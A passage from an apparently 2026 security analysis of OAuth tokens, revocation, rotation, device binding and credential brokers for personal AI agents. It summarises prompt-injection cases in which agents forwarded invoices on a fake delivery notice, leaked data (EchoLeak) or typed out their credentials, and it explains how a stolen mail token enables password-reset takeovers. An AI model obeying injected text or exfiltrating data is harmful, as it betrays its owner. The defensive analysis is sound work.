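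Microsoft's 90-day limit is also an idle limit in practice. *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (Simons, 2017) gave the permitted inactivity as 90 days and the maximum age as "until-revoked". The main exception is programs that run entirely in a web page. Their refresh tokens last 24 hours, and replacements keep the original expiry time.

GitHub has a stricter option for programs registered as GitHub Apps, whose access tokens last eight hours and whose refresh tokens last six months. The developer chooses the type of program and can switch off the eight-hour limit, so an agent's owner may have no say in how long its tokens last. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub also revokes any token that someone posts in a public repository. Anyone can report a stolen token without logging in, and GitHub will revoke it, so researchers who find a criminal's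 collection could disable most kinds of GitHub token in it within minutes.

API keys can last longest. Whoever creates an Anthropic key chooses when it expires and can't change this later, according to Anthropic's *Authentication*. Anthropic added this choice on 8 July 2026 without changing existing keys, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, so an older key in an agent's settings may never expire. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* strongly recommends an expiry date but doesn't require one, though a company's administrators can set a maximum lifetime.

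### Events that leave a stolen token working

Most people respond to a break-in by changing their password first, but this often doesn't revoke tokens. In 2015, Google planned to revoke every OAuth token when a user changed their password, but to limit disruption it decided to start with tokens that give access to mail (Google, *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, 2016). Ten years later, the rule still covers only those tokens. A new password therefore wouldn't revoke the token of an agent whose owner had carefully limited it to calendar and files, but it would revoke a token that also covered Gmail, including its calendar and file access.

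Access to mail can sometimes survive a password change. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* excludes programs built with Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, from revocation, even if they read mail. A mail program that is already connected may also stay connected until its access token expires, usually within an hour.

At Microsoft, whether a new password cancels existing tokens depends on how the user signed in and where the program runs. If the user signed in with a password, changing it cancels the tokens of programs on the user's own device. Tokens stay valid if the user signed in another way, such as with a security key. They also stay valid if the program is a "confidential client", typically one on a company's server that identifies itself with its own secret, although a thief would then need that secret too. An administrator can cancel these tokens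 by resetting the password in Microsoft's main admin centres, but not by resetting it in the Azure portal.

Signing out doesn't help much either. Microsoft's single sign-out ends browser sessions but leaves refresh tokens working, and an expired password ends neither. At Google, ending a browser session normally doesn't affect programs that hold refresh tokens.

Reinstalling and reconnecting an agent creates a new token but doesn't necessarily cancel the old one. Google allows each program 100 refresh tokens per account and invalidates the oldest only when the program exceeds that limit. Closing an account with the company that runs an agent doesn't affect the user's Google Account, so the user should still check there whether the agent has access.

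### How stolen tokens accumulate

The number of stolen tokens that work at any moment is:

usable stolen tokens = thefts per day × average days each token stays valid after the theft

At 1,000 thefts a day, one hour of validity gives 1,000 × 1/24, or about 42 usable tokens. Ninety days gives 90,000.

| Validity after the theft | Usable at any time | A credential with this lifetime |
|---|---|---|
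| 1 hour | 42 | Microsoft access token |
| 8 hours | 333 | GitHub App access token |
| 24 hours | 1,000 | Microsoft refresh token for a program in a web page |
| 7 days | 7,000 | Google refresh token for a project in testing |
| 90 days | 90,000 | Microsoft refresh token that nobody uses |
| 6 months | About 182,000 | Google refresh token that nobody uses |

The formula assumes that thefts continue at a steady rate for at least as long as a token stays valid. At the illustrative rate of 1,000 thefts a day, a thief who started today would have 30,000 usable 90-day tokens after a month and 90,000 only after three. A single break-in at a company that stores tokens would add thousands at once, and the number would then fall as they expired. Okta's infostealer sample can't be used to set a realistic rate because it shows how many tokens were in one release, not how many were stolen per day.

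A stolen token can remain valid for less or more time than its official lifetime. If thieves steal Spotify tokens at random points in their six months, the tokens have three months left on average, so the stock of valid stolen tokens is half what the full lifetime would imply. If a token expires only after a period of disuse, a thief can keep it valid by using it until somebody cancels it, so the average time it remains valid depends on how quickly owners and providers react.

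Suppose attackers steal 1,000 tokens a day, and 90% are cancelled after one day, but the other 10% go unnoticed and work for 180 days. A stolen token then works for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 180 = 18.9 days, so 18,900 are usable at any time, including 18,000 from the unnoticed 10%. If every token stopped working within seven days of the theft, the total would fall to 1,600. Expiry therefore helps most when nobody reacts to the theft, which is probably common among home users.

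Short token lifetimes reduce the number of accounts a thief can use at once, but not the number of victims. A thousand people a day still have a token stolen, and an hour may be enough to copy the most valuable mail in an account. Short lifetimes help more against a botnet, whose operator wants many accounts at the same time. Forty-two accounts would be of little use to a botnet operator, while 90,000, if one attacker held them all, would be 30% to 45% of Mirai's usual size.

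### Accounts, scope and time

Token lifetime multiplies the damage from a hijacked agent, as do the number of accounts the agent can use and the scope of its access to each. An attacker who copies the tokens of 500 agents with six accounts each, and can use them for 90 days, has 270,000 account-days of access (500 × 6 × 90). Halving both the number of accounts and the lifetime would cut this to a quarter. If each token also permitted half as much, the attacker would have about an eighth of the original access.

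Shortening the token lifetime reduces total exposure by far the most. Going from 90 days to one hour divides the total by 2,160, a reduction no owner could match by disconnecting accounts. But the days aren't equally valuable to a thief, who can copy years of old mail on the first day. Later days matter mainly for reading new messages and impersonating the owner. Scope is even harder to quantify, because permission to send mail may allow more harm than several permissions to read other data.

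One token may also cover several services. A Microsoft refresh token isn't tied to a single service, so whoever can use it can get access tokens for everything the program has permission to reach. A Google token can likewise cover mail, calendar and files. Google advises developers to request each permission only when the program needs it, but an agent that handles all three services from the first day will need most of its permissions immediately.

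### Mail as a way into other accounts

A stolen token that only permits reading mail can still let a thief take over many accounts that the owner never connected to the agent. The thief goes to another service the owner uses, enters the owner's email address and clicks "Forgot password?". The service emails a link or code, which the thief reads with the stolen token and uses to set a new password. If the token also permits deleting mail, the thief can delete the message before the owner sees it.

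According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, users can legitimately recover an account through the same steps if their organisation has set this up. Users who sign in only with emailed codes get refresh tokens that last 24 hours. If they confirm an emailed code and create a password, they get 90-day tokens instead. A thief who controlled the mailbox could therefore extend their access from a day to months.

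Cancelling the mail token doesn't undo this, because the thief now has a separate password for the other account. A second factor would stop many such resets, unless it also arrives by email. Old mail can also help a thief if it contains keys or passwords like those the Salesloft Drift attacker looked for in support records.

### What to cancel, and in what order

Neither cleaning the computer nor deleting the agent disables tokens that a thief has already copied. The owner should first disconnect the agent's computer from the internet and switch to a device they trust, because malware could steal the new credentials as well. They should then cancel access in this order:

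1. The mail account. Change the password, sign out all sessions, and remove the agent's access and that of any unfamiliar program. Check for forwarding rules and recovery addresses that the thief may have added. Mail comes first because the thief could use it to undo the later steps.
2. The agent's access to other accounts, such as calendar, files and code. Remove it in each service's own settings; Google has a page that lists linked apps. Microsoft also lets users revoke all their refresh tokens together.
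3. API keys, starting with any that can spend money. Delete each key before creating its replacement. For a routine change, OpenAI recommends the opposite order so that nothing stops working, but that would give a thief more time.
4. Credentials that the thief may have created. On GitHub, for example, when an organisation revokes one kind of personal access token, any SSH keys made with it continue to work.
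5. Chat log-ins, bot tokens and browser sessions. Sign out all devices in each service, and replace the tokens of any Telegram or Discord bots.
6. Passwords for other accounts that use the same mailbox for resets, beginning with banks and any service that has recently sent a reset message. If the computer had malware, include every password saved on it.

It is safe to reinstall the agent on a clean machine and give it new credentials only after this. Some access tokens may keep working for up to an hour after the owner cancels everything.

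Few services let an ordinary user do all this in one step. GitHub's *Revoking your credentials* describes a button that deletes all of a user's keys and tokens, but only members of companies that manage their staff's accounts can use it. In June, GitHub (2026) also gave the owners of business accounts a way to revoke all of one person's credentials. GitHub warns that revoking credentials across a company will probably break automated work, which could take months to repair. A home user has less to repair, but must visit each service and remember every account the agent could use.

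## Analysis of rotation, scoping and binding: what each contains

Refresh-token rotation can end a thief's access before the owner knows about the theft. After replacing a refresh token, the service cancels the old one but keeps a record that links the two. If someone tries to use the old token again, it has probably been copied. The service can't tell whether the owner or the thief used it, so it cancels the current token as well, and the owner has to sign in again.

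This procedure comes from RFC 9700, the OAuth security guidance from the IETF, an internet standards body. The RFC requires services to use either rotation or sender-constrained tokens for "public clients", which are programs with no secret of their own to identify them. Most programs that run on a user's own computer, as OpenClaw does, are public clients.

### Rotation in five cases

Suppose an agent has refresh token R1 and access token A1, which expires at 12:30. New access tokens last an hour. At noon, a thief copies R1 and A1.

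If the agent refreshes first, it exchanges R1 for A2 and R2 at 12:30. When the thief tries R1 at 13:00, the service refuses it and cancels R2. The thief has had the use of A1 for half an hour and gets nothing more. The agent can keep using A2 until 13:30, then stops until the owner signs in. If the thief had never tried R1, the agent would have kept working and nobody would have known about the theft.

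If the thief refreshes first, at 12:05, they get A2 and R2. When the agent presents R1 at 12:30, it raises the alarm and the service cancels R2. The agent loses access at once, but the thief can use A2 until 13:05. If the thief had refreshed again at 12:29, they would have had access until 13:29. The thief's access lasts at most until the agent's next refresh plus the lifetime of one access token. That is about two hours for an agent that refreshes hourly and 25 hours for one that runs once a day.

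If the agent is idle or deleted, only the thief presents R1. The thief exchanges R1 for R2 and R2 for R3, which looks to the service like normal renewal, until a fixed expiry date or until the owner revokes access. An owner who notices something odd and deletes the agent without revoking its access therefore makes matters worse, because the agent's next refresh would have alerted the service.

Malware on the computer can copy every new token as it arrives. The thief uses each access token for the hour it is valid and never needs to exchange a refresh token, so there is no reuse to detect. After the owner cleans the machine, the thief still has the last refresh token copied from it, and the outcome again depends on whether the thief or the owner uses that token first.

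A company that stores its customers' tokens is usually a confidential client, so a thief also needs the company's secret to renew them. But the company's servers need both, so an intruder who controls them will usually find both. RFC 9700 doesn't require rotation here, so there may be no alarm. However, the company can change its secret, which makes the stolen refresh tokens useless to the intruder unless he can read the new secret too. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449) that changing the secret leaves the refresh tokens valid. Customers therefore don't have to sign in again.

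| Case | What raises the alarm | When the thief loses access | When the agent loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refreshes first | The thief presents R1 | 12:30, when A1 expires | 13:30, when A2 expires |
| Thief refreshes first | The agent presents R1 | 13:05, when A2 expires | 12:30 |
| Agent idle or deleted | Nothing | At a fixed expiry or revocation | At the same time, if it still exists |
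| Malware copies every token | Nothing | Within an hour of clean-up and revocation | Until the owner reconnects it |
| Storing company breached | Often nothing | Within an hour of the company changing its secret | Not at all |

At the illustrative rate of 1,000 thefts a day, about 83 stolen tokens would be usable at any time if each worked for two hours. If one agent in ten were idle and its token worked for 90 days, the total would be about 9,075, with 9,000 from idle agents. Tokens therefore need a fixed expiry date as well as rotation, particularly in software that many people try briefly and then abandon.

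### False alarms and missing alarms

An agent that hasn't been hijacked can also use a refresh token twice. If its access token expires while two tasks are running, both may send R1 at the same moment. The service answers the first request with R2 and treats the second as a theft. The same can happen if a poor connection loses the reply containing R2 and the agent sends R1 again, or if the owner restores the agent's files from a backup.

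According to the developer blog hhow09, Okta lets customers set a grace period during which the old token still works, but any allowance for retries gives up some security. A thief can also use the old token during the grace period. Agents can avoid the problem of parallel requests by having one part of the program do all the refreshing while other tasks wait, but this doesn't help with lost replies.

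Some services may rotate tokens but not respond when one is reused. Django OAuth Toolkit, which developers use to issue tokens, rotates refresh tokens by default. But according to its *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* documentation, a developer has to turn on a separate setting to cancel the whole series after a reuse. Without that setting, a thief who refreshed first would apparently keep R2 and stay connected, while the service refused the agent's R1 and locked out the owner.

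Even after a correct alarm, the agent just asks the owner to sign in again, as it would after a false alarm or an ordinary expiry. The owner may well do so on a computer that still has malware. A service that detects reuse could email the owner a warning as well as returning an error to the agent.

### Narrower access for a mail agent

The morning mail agent that obeyed a false delivery notice and forwarded ten invoices had one token, which let it read, send and delete mail and access the calendar and files.

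Now suppose the owner divides the work into separate tasks. Ordinary software fetches last night's messages with a read-only token, removes password resets and log-in codes, and passes the rest to a model that has no tools. The calendar has its own token. Another task can write replies, but software outside the agent holds each one until the owner sees its recipient and attachments on a phone and approves it.

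The same delivery notice can still distort the summary, but it can't make the summarising model send anything. If it reaches the task that writes replies, the owner sees a request to send ten invoices to a stranger. A thief who copies the read-only token can still read the whole mailbox for an hour, because only the software in front of the token limits access to last night's mail. The agent is also somewhat less convenient, since it can no longer summarise the mail and deal with anything urgent in one go.

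OAuth supports part of this arrangement. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig's *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707) defines a way for a program to say where it will use an access token. In its example, the user approves access to a calendar and contacts, and the program gets a separate access token for each. If the contacts service leaks its token, nobody can use it on the calendar. But the refresh token still covers both, so a thief who copies it can get either kind of access token. To separate the two fully, the owner has to approve them separately and keep the refresh tokens apart.

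A program can also trade a broad token for a narrower one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) gives an example in which the new token works at one internal service for one minute. The broad token stays valid, so the exchange protects the owner only if the agent never sees that token. Cancelling the broad token doesn't automatically cancel tokens already obtained with it, which is a good reason to limit the narrower tokens' lifetimes to minutes.

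RFC 8693 also distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent's requests appear to the service to come from the owner, while a delegation token can name both the owner and the agent acting for them. A mail service could then let the owner send freely but ask for confirmation before the agent sends anything. It could also cut off the agent without signing out the owner.

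Approval has to happen outside the agent, since a hijacked agent could describe a harmful action as harmless. Zavodchik and Ganor (2026), in *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, recommend showing the user where a sensitive request came from and the steps that led to it. Frequent prompts would wear owners down, as happened to the OpenClaw user who gave up on them. Requiring approval only for sending to new recipients, deleting data, spending money and changing permissions would mean far fewer prompts, but an attacker could still misuse anything the agent is allowed to do without approval.

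### Tokens tied to a device

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, meaning that anyone who has a copy can use it. A sender-constrained token works only together with a secret key. In the method that Fett and colleagues describe:

1. The program creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. When it asks for tokens, it signs a short proof with the private key, and the service ties the tokens to the public key.
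3. It signs a new proof for every later request, covering the type of request, its web address, the time and a fingerprint of the access token.
4. The service refuses the request if the signature doesn't match the key.

A thief with R1 and A1 but no private key can't use either. This protects an idle agent, which rotation can't do, and stops the thief at the first attempt instead of after an hour or two. It also makes retries safer, because a second use of R1 must come from a program that can sign with the same key.

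All this depends on where the key is stored. A thief who copies OpenClaw's credential folder would also get any key in it, so the key needs to be in protected storage that can sign proofs without revealing it. Even then, malware can request signatures while it is on the machine. It could also create proofs with future dates and copy them elsewhere, unless the service requires each proof to contain a fresh, unpredictable value. Fett and colleagues consider the related problem of malicious code running inside a web application and conclude that there is probably no feasible defence at this level except keeping such code out.

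Mail providers can tie only the refresh token to a key and keep issuing ordinary access tokens, so they wouldn't have to change every service at once. A thief who copied an agent's files would then have access for at most an hour instead of months. For personal agents, this looks like the single technical change that adds the most security for the effort, provided that the agent's developers protect the key.

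Browsers can bind log-in cookies in a similar way. Google has given Chrome Device Bound Session Credentials, which link a session to one device so that a stolen cookie fails elsewhere, according to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026). Cookies like those in the infostealer collection would be much less useful to thieves if websites adopted it. A company can also accept log-ins only from approved internet addresses, which suits an agent on a server better than one on a laptop. Neither measure stops an attacker who steers an agent on the owner's machine, because the agent's requests come from the right device and address.

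### Brokers that keep secrets from the agent

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the tokens and makes requests for the agent. When the agent asks for Tuesday's messages, the broker fetches them and returns them without the token. A broker would have prevented Okta's agent from typing its whole credential store into a web form, because the agent would have held no tokens.

Project Navi, a company that responded to a US government consultation, proposes three compartments for software-development agents: an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a runner with the power to act. The agent gets temporary permission for particular actions, and a person gives consent where needed. Okta sells a vault that supplies a credential limited to the task when the agent acts, then expires it immediately. Arcade, which sells tools for connecting agents, explains that MCP connectors can also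 open a separate browser window for a sign-in, which keeps passwords and tokens out of the model's text.

As with Anthropic's vault, an attacker could still misuse the agent's tools, so a broker should limit actions too, for instance by refusing to send mail to new addresses. The broker also has to run where the agent can't read its memory or change its rules. On a home computer, that means at least a separate user account, and an agent with administrator rights could get around that separation. A hosted broker avoids this problem but is another central token store.

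### A hijacked agent has a valid token

Rotation, short lifetimes and device binding are all meant to ensure that only the program the owner authorized can use a token. A hijacked agent is still that program, so it passes these checks. It sends the attacker's request with its own token, from its own device, signed with its own key. When the access token expires, the agent refreshes it in the normal way, and the attacker's access continues along with the owner's. An attacker can therefore steer the agent for a month even if each token lasts only five minutes.

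The table sets the main controls against the three kinds of hold an attacker may have.

| Control | Steers the agent | Controls the computer | Has copied credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation with reuse detection | No effect | No effect while malware copies new tokens | Ends access once both thief and agent refresh |
| Short-lived access tokens | No effect, since the agent renews them | Little effect | Strong, unless the thief also has the refresh token |
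| Narrower scope | Limits what the agent can do | Limits each token found | Limits each token copied |
| Approval for risky actions | Strong if the owner checks carefully | Works only if approval happens on another device | Works only if the service or broker enforces it |
| Sender-constrained tokens | No effect | Attacker can use the key while present | Strong if the key can't be copied |
| Credential broker | Prevents disclosure but not misuse | Helps only if the broker is out of reach | Leaves fewer credentials to copy |
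| Revocation | Works until the owner reconnects the agent | Works until the owner adds new credentials | Ends access, sometimes after an hour's delay |
| Separation from untrusted text | Strong | No effect | No effect |

Only scope limits, approval and separation offer much protection against an attacker who steers the agent through text. Cancelling the token interrupts the attack, but if the attacker's instructions are still in AGENTS.md, the owner will reconnect a hijacked agent and give it a new token.

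### Whether identity controls are enough

Okta argues that prompts "are not a security boundary" and that enforcement belongs in identity and authorisation. It says an agent should have its own identity, and software should decide separately whether to allow each action. Zavodchik and Ganor of Akamai focus on the text instead. They want the owner's commands and outside material processed separately, with different privileges, and they doubt that careful prompting can achieve this.

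Okta's own example, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak, is a hard case for the identity view. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot take data from a company's files and send it out through trusted Microsoft domains. Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2025, before any mass exploitation. As Okta says, Copilot had permission for every individual action and only the combination was harmful, so ordinary identity checks would have passed each action.

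Okta's answer is to judge each action in context. An agent might be allowed to use both sales and payroll data but not to send customer data to an outside address when the instruction came from an email attachment. The rule is sensible, but software can enforce it only with a record of where the instruction came from, and it generally has no such record once an email and the owner's request have been mixed in one prompt. The rule needs the kind of tracking that Zha and Wang built into RTW-A, so Okta's approach depends on much of the separation that Zavodchik and Ganor call for.

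The separate processing that Zavodchik and Ganor recommend depends in turn on identity controls. It protects the owner only if the part that reads strangers' mail has fewer permissions, and tokens are one way to enforce that. Zavodchik and Ganor also recommend separate credentials for each service.

How much identity controls can do depends on the task. An agent that only reads and summarizes mail can work with a read-only token and no way to send anything, which leaves an attacker who injects instructions little to exploit. An agent that answers strangers' mail needs to read untrusted text, see private data and send messages. Its token must permit the same actions an attacker wants to take, so identity controls can't be enough. Many owners want a personal agent for this kind of work. Zavodchik and Ganor describe a pessimistic view, that such an agent can never be secure, and a pragmatic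 one, that owners can accept less autonomy in return for less risk. The pragmatic view seems right for most uses, but it means giving up part of what makes the agent attractive.

Few experiments have tested these controls. Okta ran 10,000 simulated attacks on different types of agent and found a steep trade-off between usefulness and safety. Agents with broad access did useful work but were open to injections that spread between systems, while the safe ones were little better than single-purpose apps. Okta doesn't explain how it built the attacks or measured usefulness, and it uses the result to introduce its own products. The AgentWorm tests are better evidence for separation, since discarding the sandbox stopped the worm in every trial, but they didn't vary the agents' tokens. Nobody seems to have published a test of rotation, sender-constrained tokens or narrow scopes on hijacked personal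 agents. The standards specify fairly exactly how rotation and binding should work, so experiments are most needed on approval, which depends on how carefully tired owners read a prompt.

### Warning other services early

A service that discovers a stolen log-in can cancel its own tokens, but other services that rely on the same log-in may not find out for days. Shared security signals are meant to shorten this delay. One company sends another a message, for example that a user's session has ended or an account is compromised, and the recipient can then cancel access too. The OpenID Foundation, which develops log-in standards, has published a standard for these messages called the Shared Signals Framework.

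Such a message could reach every connected service within seconds, while owners would need hours to work through their accounts. However, the companies must have agreed to exchange signals, and the recipient must decide what to do with each one. A self-hosted OpenClaw agent has no company to send or receive them. The signals would work best between large account providers, and for agents that a company runs for its customers.

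### Cutting off thousands of agents

In a large outbreak, waiting for each owner would take too long. Three kinds of company could act on many agents at once.

The service that issued the tokens has the most direct control. Salesforce helped cancel all of Drift's tokens in a day because they belonged to one program. This may be harder with OpenClaw, because some owners connect it to Gmail through a project they registered themselves. Google would then have to recognise thousands of small, separate programs by their behaviour. A shared registration has the opposite drawback. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that two hundred agents behind one host program share one identity, so a service can't tell which of them misused a token. The service might then have to cut off all of them.

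The model provider can suspend an owner's key or block requests that contain the attacker's text. Either measure would stop the agent within minutes, even if it had dozens of connected accounts. But neither would cancel copied tokens or remove malware, and some owners could switch to another provider or run a model themselves.

The skill marketplace can remove a malicious skill and warn those who installed it. This prevents new infections from that source, but doesn't by itself delete installed copies, change infected instruction files or revoke credentials. The marketplace is the weakest of the three during an outbreak and perhaps the most useful before one.

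*MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (rohitraj.tech, 2026) describes an MCP extension, released in June 2026, that lets a company's log-in system grant access to every approved connector when an employee signs in. Employers may soon be able to use the same system to withdraw all of that access at once.

Mass revocation can itself do a lot of damage. Suppose 1,000 of a million agents are hijacked, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. Revoking the credentials of every flagged agent would cut off 950 hijacked agents and 9,990 healthy ones. Some of their owners might depend on them for work or medical appointments, and all would have to sign in again. An attacker who could forge warnings or take over an administrator's account could cause the same outage deliberately.

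It is also unclear who should have this power. A mail provider that sells its own agent has a commercial reason to cut off other companies' agents quickly, and users may have no practical way to appeal. Smaller steps would reduce both problems. A service could first block sending but still allow reading, limit how many new recipients an agent may write to in a day, or ask owners to confirm recent activity. These steps would slow a spam or worm outbreak considerably, but they would do much less against a botnet that only reads mail. To stop that, the service would have to end read access too.

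### Rules for agents at the end of 2026

MCP has the most detailed authorisation rules written for agents' connections, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. If a web connector uses it, the agent's program must name that connector when it requests a token, and the connector must reject tokens issued for anyone else. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a connector from passing the agent's token to another service. Access tokens should be short-lived, and services must rotate refresh tokens for public clients.

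These rules would contain many thefts from a single connector, but they have gaps that matter for personal agents. The access tokens are still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A connector running on the owner's computer in the usual way doesn't follow the rules. It takes its credentials from the program's environment, where other software may be able to read them.

The rules on scope can also conflict. A program should ask only for the permissions it needs, but when it needs another, it should request it together with all those it asked for before, to save the user from repeated prompts. Over several months, an agent could build up a token covering every task it has ever done. The IETF's advice to limit the damage from leaked tokens would favour letting unused permissions lapse.

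Tabata (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, regards the July changes as established log-in practice applied to agents and sees no need for a fundamentally new model. That is reasonable for the connection between a program and a service, but it doesn't settle what an agent should be allowed to do after reading a malicious email. Tigera, which sells software to control this, notes that the protocol leaves such decisions to others. A token can be valid "but still too risky for a specific operation", according to *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*.

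*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), an IETF work in progress, extends the advice in RFC 9700 to more recently discovered threats. Two proposals by individuals, also in progress at the IETF, would make delegation clearer. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) sets out a consistent way for tokens to show that an agent is acting for a person. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that pass through several agents and would let the last service check who was involved. Both would help investigators and allow more selective revocation, but a correct record that the owner's agent sent a message doesn't show whose instructions it was following.

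The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage with agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in February how organisations should revoke agents' keys, limit their permissions and reduce harm after a prompt injection. They also proposed tracking where an agent's data comes from, which would support the separation that identity controls lack. NIST received over 600 responses and was still planning its demonstration project in November, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

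NIST's advice on tokens in general is further along than its work on agents. In September it published final guidelines on how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens to protect them from misuse (NIST, 2026), as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The planned project on agents will concentrate on businesses, because they have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use. Booth and colleagues leave personal agents for a possible later stage.
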